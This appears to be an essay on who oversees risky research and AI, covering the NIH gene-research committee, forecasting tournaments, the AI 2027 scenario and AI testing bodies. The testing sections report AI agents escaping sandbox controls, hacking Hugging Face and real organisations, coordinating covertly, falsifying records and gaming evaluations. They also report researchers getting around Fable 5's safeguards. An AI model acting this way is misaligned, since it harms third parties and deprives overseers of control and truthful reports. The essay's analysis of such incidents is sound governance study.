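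Steven Rosenberg, a surgeon at the National Cancer Institute, brought the first such plan to a vote in 1988. He and his colleagues wanted to take immune cells from cancer patients, add a bacterial gene and return the cells to the patients. The gene would not treat the cancer, but it would let the researchers track the cells. In *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, Rosenberg describes what happened after the committee's first vote, which was split:

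1. On 18 October James Wyngaarden, who was then the director, refused to go ahead on a divided vote and asked for unanimity.
2. The researchers gave the committee more data. On 9 December it approved the trial by 13 votes to none, with one abstention.
3. At the next meeting, in January 1989, the activist Jeremy Rifkin announced that he was suing to stop the trial because the review had been inadequate. Many disabled people had come to support him. He warned that the trial would begin an era of human genetic engineering in which disabled people, minorities and workers might become its targets.
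4. NIH settled the lawsuit, and the researchers treated the first patient on 22 May.

Rosenberg thought the unanimity requirement strange, since even his own research group rarely agreed about anything contentious. It also gave each member something close to a veto, which the committee's ordinary voting did not. But a director who expected a public fight had good reason to want the committee's united support. More data could not resolve Rifkin's main objection, which was about where the technique would lead. The organizers of Asilomar had put off the same question 14 years earlier.

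### Giving up approvals

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has legal authority to regulate medicines, also reviewed gene-therapy trials, so researchers often needed permission from two agencies. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* describes how the committee's role shrank. In 1995 NIH and the FDA agreed to decide together which trials the committee needed to review.

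In July 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the committee and leave approvals to the FDA. After receiving public comments, it decided to keep the committee. Under the revised plan in NIH (1996), the committee would shrink from 25 members to 15 and discuss new kinds of trials in public without approving them. The committee itself recommended the changes, which NIH (1997) made final.

A patient's death in a gene-therapy trial in 1999 brought calls for closer scrutiny. NIH later asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health, whether the committee still needed to review individual trials. The institute's 2013 review found that many trials were no longer novel and that other regulators could keep them safe. It recommended that the committee review only the exceptional ones. In 2016 NIH let local review boards decide which trials were exceptional. NIH proposed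 ending the committee's reviews in August 2018 and ended them in April 2019. It also renamed the committee and broadened its job to advising NIH on emerging biotechnologies.

### Self-restraint, or keeping the decision from the public?

The United States avoided restrictive laws. Berg believed this was because scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, but there is less evidence of that trust. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings about research at the city's universities. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate it in 1977 and 1978.

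Fredrickson did not think the guidelines were enough. In April 1977 he told a Senate subcommittee that a group of federal agencies, which he chaired, had agreed that the country needed a new law. Fredrickson explained in *Summary Statement on Recombinant DNA Technology* (1977) that no existing law clearly covered all the research. His group wanted the government to license laboratories and register their projects. Bills to regulate the research failed after scientists lobbied hard against them and Congress divided over how strict to be. Self-restraint probably helped prevent legislation by giving Congress a working system it could leave alone, but it was not enough by itself.

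Other critics accused scientists of taking over a decision that belonged to the public. Asilomar is good evidence for this charge. The organizers chose who came, most of those present had a professional interest in the research, and the organizers later asked the National Academy of Sciences not to let anyone copy the recordings. Berg acknowledged that the participants did not want to leave the rules "to be set by others". The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH should not regulate research it also funded.

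But journalists attended and reported the arguments, and NIH later held public hearings and published thousands of pages of records. The scientists' self-interest did not weaken the rules, which were stricter than the danger justified because the scientists had left out experts on infection. The criticism is more convincing about the questions the scientists left out. They knew more than the public about whether a bacterium could survive outside a laboratory, but they had no special right to decide that gene therapy could wait.

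### Where the power lay

The committee did gain some power after 1976. Even a biologist who understood the evidence and thought an experiment was safe needed the committee's certificate to do it with NIH money. But NIH controlled the grants, and its director could reject the committee's advice or send it back, as Wyngaarden did. The committee's reviews have ended, but funding still depends on following the guidelines. A university that receives federal money for this kind of research has to follow them even in its privately funded projects, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*.

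The conflict of interest that troubled Chargaff probably made it easier for NIH to loosen its control. NIH existed to support research, so strict rules got in the way of its main work. It also had evidence to justify loosening them. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without documented harm to public health. Such evidence can build up quickly when experiments are small and frequent.

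With gene therapy, NIH could also hand approvals to the FDA, which already had the legal authority to grant them. The FDA could not easily replace the committee's open meetings, because it has to keep much of what companies tell it confidential. In 1996 NIH ended the committee's vote but kept its public discussions, which continued for another two decades.

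## Forecasts offered to governments and the public

NIH could relax its rules on genetic engineering because it had a record of safe experiments. A technology that doesn't exist yet has no such record, so governments preparing for one have to rely on forecasts. People can check many forecasts against events, which is rarely possible with other advice. But a government can ignore an accurate forecast or act on a bad one, so a forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether it changed anyone's decision.

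### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams submitted daily probabilities for questions about world politics, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. IARPA asked nearly 500 questions, most of which had an answer within a year.

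The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited thousands of volunteers for it. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that a tutorial of about an hour made volunteers roughly 10% more accurate for a whole year. Volunteers who worked in online teams did 23% better than those who worked alone. After the first year, the project called the best 2% superforecasters and put them into elite teams. About 70% of superforecasters kept that rank from one year to the next, so they were not just lucky.

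The project then averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, and moved the result away from 50%. A simple version of the last step turns an average p into:

p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

Squaring the odds turns an average forecast of 70% into 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The reason is that each forecaster knows only some of the evidence. If ten people have different clues and each says 70%, someone with all ten clues would probably be more confident.

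IARPA used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a lower score is better. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.28. Someone who really believes 80% can therefore expect a score of 0.32 for saying 80% and 0.34 for saying 90%. This penalty discourages the kind of exaggeration that the biologists in Crawford and Sobel's model had a reason for, but it is only strong enough if forecasters care more about their score than about what the government does with the forecast.

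IARPA compared the teams' forecasts with the plain average of a control group's forecasts. It wanted the teams to beat that average by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project beat it by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

People often add that the project beat intelligence analysts who had secret information by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) found that much of this gap came from the project's better way of combining forecasts. Amateurs and analysts did about equally well when both used prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast. A government could therefore gain a lot by combining its own analysts' judgements differently.

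The tournament provides less evidence about forecasts of transformative technology, because its questions were precise and had quick answers. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts did little better than chance on questions about five years ahead.

### What governments did with the method

American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network from 2010 to 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed people involved and found that it struggled to become part of the agencies' regular work, largely because of bureaucratic obstacles. In April 2020 the British government started a similar internal platform called Cosmic Bazaar. A year later *The Economist* reported that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it.

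These figures measure how much officials forecast, not what they decided. An official who changed a plan because of a secret forecast might never say so, but what happened to the American market suggests that accuracy alone doesn't get officials to pay attention to forecasts. One likely reason is that a scoring rule rewards forecasters for being right, not for explaining their reasoning. A minister who hears that the chance of a coup is 30% can't check the figure in time to use it, and may prefer an analyst who gives reasons.

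Measurements have a clearer route into policy than forecasts do. British, Dutch and EU documents on AI cite research by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field. Its figures may have influenced the amount of computing power above which the EU's AI law imposes extra duties on a model's developer.

### The Policy Analysis Market

A forecasting tool can also fail before it produces any forecasts. In 2003 DARPA, the US military's research agency, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where people would bet small sums on political, economic and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries. If a bet that pays $1 when a government falls sells for 30 cents, traders collectively think the chance is about 30%. The designers, who included the economist Robin Hanson, also wanted bets on combinations of events, so that officials could see what traders expected a particular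 policy to lead to.

On 28 July Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the project at a press conference. Its website had shown a few sample bets, including one on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Wyden called it a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before anyone had made a trade.

The critics' one practical objection was that terrorists could profit by betting on their own attacks. But the stakes were too small to make this worthwhile, and such a bet would have warned the authorities. Hardly anyone in those two days asked whether the market would be accurate. Hanson later studied hundreds of press articles and found that the better-informed ones were more favorable to the project, though as one of its designers he was not a neutral judge.

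Besides the betting, people had reason to be suspicious of the office behind the market, which was developing Total Information Awareness, a programme to search huge amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. Critics saw the market as one more scheme from people who already seemed to want too much power. In IARPA's later tournament, volunteers also made forecasts about wars and falling governments, but they competed for scores instead of profits, and there was no comparable outcry.

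### Experts who would not converge

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament on threats to human survival. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. The institute paid prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasons. Because no one could score a forecast of extinction if it came true, the institute also rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

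The final median forecasts for the period up to 2100 were still far apart:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe of any kind kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI causes a catastrophe on that scale | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument had barely brought the two groups closer. The institute then spent weeks with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. At the end, the worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants looked for events that would resolve the disagreement by 2030, but the best one they found would have closed about a twentieth of the gap.

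So far, governments cannot use the two groups' accuracy to choose between them. On questions that had answers by 2025, the institute found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, and that forecasters with better scores were neither more nor less worried about extinction. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025.

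The institute's regular panel on AI also seems to underestimate progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in every job that is mainly not physical. Even so, the institute wrote in another 2026 study that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A minister who relied on the median expert's forecast might therefore prepare too late.

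### A forecast in the form of a story

The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, tried to reach people with a story instead of a list of probabilities. Its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Much of his reputation came from a 2021 blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged the post to be right about nearly everything.

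In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, which describes the near future in steps of a few months. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research, China steals one of its models in February 2027, and by the end of that year AI is better than people at every task. Readers can choose between an ending in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. The group played war games to work out how governments might react, and more than 100 people commented on a draft.

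Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the forecast. Most forecasters never get that much attention from a government, but there is no evidence that Vance decided anything differently because of the forecast.

A detailed story can also seem more certain than it is. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had to pick specific goals for the AI in the story, although they gave that choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. If a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening. Yet psychologists have known since the 1980s that people often find a story more believable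 when it has more details.

Kokotajlo accepted this in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun. He said this exact scenario was extremely unlikely and that he wanted other people to write different ones. A contest for new scenarios drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

The title *AI 2027* also caused confusion. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but his median, given in a footnote on the website, was 2028. Newspapers later reported that he had moved his forecast later, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected their accounts.

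#### How the authors graded themselves

Because the scenario has dates and numbers in it, anyone can check it. The authors did so first, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026):

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
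| When the leading company would be worth $500 billion | June | October |
| The leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. Averaging all 15 predictions equally would have given 75% or 84%, but nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, so they preferred 65%. They also admitted that an error in a graph they had published made their forecast of how long a task AI could handle look more aggressive than what their model had predicted. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

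Forecasters who grade their own work can be lenient, and rating most of the predictions without numbers "on pace" was partly a matter of judgement. But the misses they reported are specific and some are embarrassing, which makes the grades more credible. Others also overestimated progress on the programming test. In a survey of forecasters, the typical prediction for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual score was 81%. The same forecasters predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies actually earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores, so long-term expectations may influence short-term forecasts.

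### Do forecasts of a race encourage one?

Critics worry that a forecast like *AI 2027* could help bring about what it describes. In the simple model of two countries that both prefer joint restraint, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose an American official puts that chance at 70%, then reads a vivid account of Chinese spies stealing an AI model and lowers it to 60%. Restraint now has an expected value of 2.4 and racing 2.6, so she recommends racing. If Chinese officials read the same account and expect her to react this way, they will race too, and the forecast will look accurate.

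A footnote to *AI 2027*, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, states that some people mix prediction and recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this". But others may still use the scenario in ways its writers did not intend. Critics also point out that many of its assumptions, such as the huge value of being first, would help OpenAI raise money.

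Kokotajlo told Sun that he took this charge seriously and it kept him up at night. He expected AI companies to cite the scenario to investors and to use it as an excuse for neglecting safety. But he thought they would find other excuses if it didn't exist, and that the public needed to know where AI was heading. He compared staying silent to not warning bus passengers that they were being driven toward a cliff, for fear that the driver would speed up.

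His first answer is convincing about the companies, since Altman and Musk were already afraid of losing to Google in 2015, ten years before *AI 2027* appeared. It is weaker for governments, because an official who has paid little attention to AI may get her first idea of what China will do from a forecast. The warning could still be worth the risk if readers see an alternative to racing. The scenario's slower ending offered one, and the authors later wrote a much longer one.

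Another worry is that AI systems trained on such stories will behave like the AIs in them. Kokotajlo was less troubled by this. He agreed that companies should remove the stories from the training data, but argued that nobody should trust a system whose safety depended on the fiction in that data.

### From forecast to plan

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario the United States and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI developers must publish their research, and companies in several countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders. If the agreement collapses, each side can destroy the computing centres built under it, so that neither can use them to race faster than before.

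Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country acts in its own interest. He describes the plan as a minimum standard and suggests that readers ask whether a politician's proposal leads to a better outcome. He chose not to be a co-author, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely.

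The plan makes it harder to tell what the group is forecasting. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that everything except the main recommendations is a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them, but he admitted that the authors could have made this clearer. For example, the scenario has the US government pay its citizens a dividend and foreigners a smaller one. The authors recommend a dividend with some foreign aid, but the smaller payment to foreigners is only their guess at what politicians would accept.

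The plan also gives readers a reason to distrust the group's dates, because an agreement with China seems more urgent if superintelligence is close. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI to take over all coding was 2029. By July he thought there was an even chance that it would take over all AI research, a harder job, by the end of 2028, which helps the case for the plan. But the group had already been working on Plan A for months when it published the 65% figure, and that figure made the plan look less urgent. The group had also been open about fearing the race, so readers of *AI 2027* already had reason to suspect a bias. Publishing the plan shows readers more exactly what the group wants, so they can more easily allow for that bias.

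Critics of *AI 2027* had mostly argued about its dates and format, but some readers of the plan immediately asked who would be in charge. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten objected that somebody would decide how fast AI may advance, and asked what would stop that person from abusing the position. Kokotajlo finds this objection frustrating because each country would regulate its own companies and the authors had tried hard to prevent monopolies. His answer is fair, but governments would still gain much more control over AI research, and if Ngo is right, people will judge such a plan by its effect on the balance of power. Other readers doubt that the plan will reach anyone powerful, and one in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread *AI 2040* thought much of it too strange to persuade politicians.

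The Congressional Budget Office has more reason than Kokotajlo to avoid recommending policies, because Congress relies on its estimates, whereas anyone who distrusts him can use another forecast. He has gained fame, but nobody needs his approval. His group can probably stay credible on predictions that outsiders can check within a year or two, as long as it keeps publishing the ones it gets wrong.

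Its forecasts of what would happen under Plan A, by contrast, can be tested only if governments try the plan. The authors put the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if they did, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

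## Organizations that test AI models

A forecast about AI may take years to check, but people can test a finished model as soon as they have access to it. Outsiders usually need the company's permission to test a model before its release. The best-known testers in Britain and the United States depend on this permission, and none of them can forbid a release. They can still affect what happens to a model if a company or government acts on their findings.

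### Who tests, who pays and who lets them in

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which funds it. Its researchers look for dangerous abilities in AI models and for ways around the safeguards that make models refuse harmful requests. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this work is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers make their systems more secure. It describes the institute's collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

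The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national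 security testing* (2026). This lets testers see what a model can do, including things it would refuse to do for ordinary users.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The companies therefore decide whether CAISI sees a model, and the administration has a large influence on what CAISI looks for. Neither the companies nor the administration has much reason to ask CAISI to investigate a danger that would embarrass them both.

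METR, a non-profit in California, studies what AI systems can do without human help and whether those abilities could become dangerous. Donors pay for most of its work. It does not take payment from companies for independent assessments, but it accepts free use of their models.

### What OpenAI allowed METR to see

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack computer systems. It ran them as agents, AI systems that work through long tasks with little supervision. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to a research model that only its staff could use.

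OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees did the work with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI's offices | Two days at first, then two more visits, for a total of six days |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents |
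| Questions | Seven that the two sides had agreed on; OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope |
| Evidence | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of single agents' actions and reasoning |
| The main model | No access; OpenAI said its own researchers had none either |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | METR could publish, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work |

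METR's summary of the terms lists no explicit right for OpenAI to delay the report. But a company that must approve every non-public detail can delay a report by disputing those details, and METR and OpenAI did negotiate how to describe what OpenAI removed. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning; OpenAI let it publish 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR's main protection was that it could tell readers about the redactions. It wrote at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

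The findings were still embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records METR examined.

Some readers of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, thought the terms were unacceptable. One wrote in the LessWrong discussion that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite METR again. Another complained that METR had used OpenAI's own models to read the records, including a model that had taken part in the incident. Three people could not have read that much material in six days, but METR found a case in which the model's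 account understated an agent's deceptive behaviour. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more data when they did not have enough.

METR wrote in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this concern had affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its main claims.

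A tester can feel this pressure even if nobody pays it. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that a tester who publishes everything has a 20% chance of another invitation after each investigation, while a tester who leaves out the most embarrassing tenth has an 80% chance. If r is the chance of another invitation, the expected number of investigations is:

1 ÷ (1 − r)

The frank tester can expect 1.25 investigations and the tactful one 5. The tactful tester leaves out a tenth of each but can still expect to publish the equivalent of 4.5 full investigations. It can sincerely believe that tact serves the public, and it may be right, unless the missing tenth is what the public most needed to know. If the law guaranteed access, r would be the same for both, and tact would not get a tester more investigations.

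### Decisions that companies made on their own evidence

OpenAI announced on 28 July, the day before METR's first visit began, that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it, as a reader in the LessWrong discussion noted. But its engineers, who had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May, had not understood what it meant until an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

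METR may have had more effect on what OpenAI did next. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. METR's public report came out eight days later, but OpenAI had seen two earlier versions by then. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says only that METR's assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis. This is weak evidence that METR changed any decision, since OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company and it had plenty of other reasons to pause.

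The investigation did change what outsiders could know, because they could compare METR's account with the one OpenAI published the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen OpenAI's account in advance and did not vouch for it.

Disclosure by one company can also lead another to check itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI revealed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These tests had taken place in an outside contractor's environment, so involving an outsider had not made them safe.

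The UK institute had a similar problem. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), it announced on 4 August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. This finding led the institute directly to change how it runs its tests, but that decision was only about its own work. A body that handles powerful models with weakened safeguards can cause an accident itself, so somebody needs to check its precautions too.

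### How one finding took a model off the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

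On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter had not explained the security concern in any detail.

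The finding seems to have been much less alarming than the government's response suggested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including older and less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but CyberScoop also reported that the abilities were not cutting-edge. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

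The government is unlikely to have acted that week without Amazon's report, so the finding meets Dahl's condition that the decision-makers would probably have done something else without it. The researchers influenced officials, who then used their authority over Anthropic. CAISI's effect on the decision to lift the controls is harder to judge, because Anthropic had also installed the filter and promised to cooperate more closely with the government.

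The same government had ruled out compulsory approval of AI models ten days before it imposed the controls. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the scheme covered, using secret tests of their hacking ability. The order said that nothing in this part of it authorised a compulsory licence or advance clearance. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the scheme "voluntary in form" but noted how much new government machinery it created.

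Export controls gave officials another way to stop a release. When they lifted the controls, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Axios also reported that OpenAI had just limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after a government request. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the same limited release as a government-mandated preview. A company may see little difference between a request and an order when the government has just forced a rival's model off the market.

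In February, before the June dispute, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it declined to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to some models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them. CAISI still has no legal veto, but it works for a department that can restrict exports. Like a surveyor whose report banks require, it could become a gatekeeper without any change to its formal powers.

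Secrecy makes the new scheme harder to check. One critic in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* objected that most AI company employees have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether the rules cover the model they are training. The critic also asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer.

### Testing without enforcement

ControlAI thinks that METR's plan leaves out the hardest part, which is making companies act on what the tests find. As ControlAI describes the plan, METR improves its tests until one detects something very dangerous, tells a company or government, and hopes that someone will act. "Detection without enforcement is insufficient," ControlAI argues, because nothing stops a company from ignoring the report and continuing.

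The investigation at OpenAI supports this objection. METR could not require OpenAI to fix anything, and could not even examine what OpenAI planned to fix. But ControlAI's alternative, a ban on developing superintelligence, would also need testers to find out whether a company was building a forbidden system. A court or foreign government would want that evidence before punishing anyone.

In the dispute over Fable 5, officials acted on thin evidence within three days of the release, and customers around the world lost access to the model for almost three weeks over abilities that older models already had. Better tests might have led to a narrower order, or to none. Testing makes good enforcement possible, but ControlAI is right that someone other than the testers must have the authority and the will to act.

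### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow down. He committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Such access would solve some of the problems METR faced in its investigation at OpenAI, when it had six days, seven questions and no access to the main model.

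Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the pledge but point out three advantages a bank supervisor has that an evaluator with a desk in the building and a right to publish lacks. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who annoys it. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows this in advance. The supervisor can also act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

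Under one proposal, AI companies would pay into a common fund, so that no company pays its own evaluators directly. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The evaluators could also halt a training run above a stated size, the release of a model above a stated level of ability, or the use of agents outside a closed test environment.

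A common fund would reduce the financial pressure on evaluators but would not remove the risk of capture. Evaluators would still depend on the company they were testing for access and for help understanding what they saw. They would also work beside its staff every day, and some would hope to be hired there. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that people who can do this work often come from AI companies or later join them. They want a waiting period before evaluators can join a company, and they suggest asking who can dismiss the evaluators and who pays their pensions.

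A contract, rather than a new law, could give evaluators the right to order a halt, but Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company might withdraw from the contract just when a halt would cost it most. If the company could not withdraw, the evaluators would have become an authoritative body. Their decisions might then be worth billions of dollars to the company or its rivals, so both would have a strong reason to influence who was appointed. The evaluators' aims might also change, as in the model of a committee that gains authority.

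Authority also has no effect if its holder hesitates to use it. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it had not used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. Permanent access does not guarantee that evaluators will understand what they see, either. OpenAI's own engineers had access in May and still took about two months to recognise the problem.

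### Access and audits required by law

A law could give testers the right to inspect AI models without the power to approve them. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which one LessWrong reader suggested as an example to follow, can demand evidence after a plane crash and publish what it finds, but a different agency decides whether planes may fly. A similar body for AI could investigate a serious incident without the company's invitation, and the company could not edit its conclusions. The body would gain some power from access to information that others could not obtain, but companies would not need its permission to release a model.

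METR has called for investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need: the ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour, complete records, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI gave METR only part of this. Investigators with all of it would know many of a company's secrets, so the law would also have to limit what they could publish or take to another employer.

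Gatekeeping becomes a bigger risk if a company must wait for a test before releasing a model. A testing office with too few staff could then delay releases without finding anything wrong. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns of regulatory capture that lets only a few models through, and calls for a predictable process with standards that companies know in advance. Published standards would also make it easier for outsiders to notice if the office favored one company over another.

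The EU's AI Act keeps the warning separate from the decision. It provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different kinds of task. Articles 90 to 93 of the Act set out the steps:

1. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
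2. The panel sends the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, an alert that gives the facts and its reasons.
3. The Commission informs a board of national representatives. It may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model, with help from independent experts if it wants.
4. If it finds a serious risk, it may ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that does not comply.

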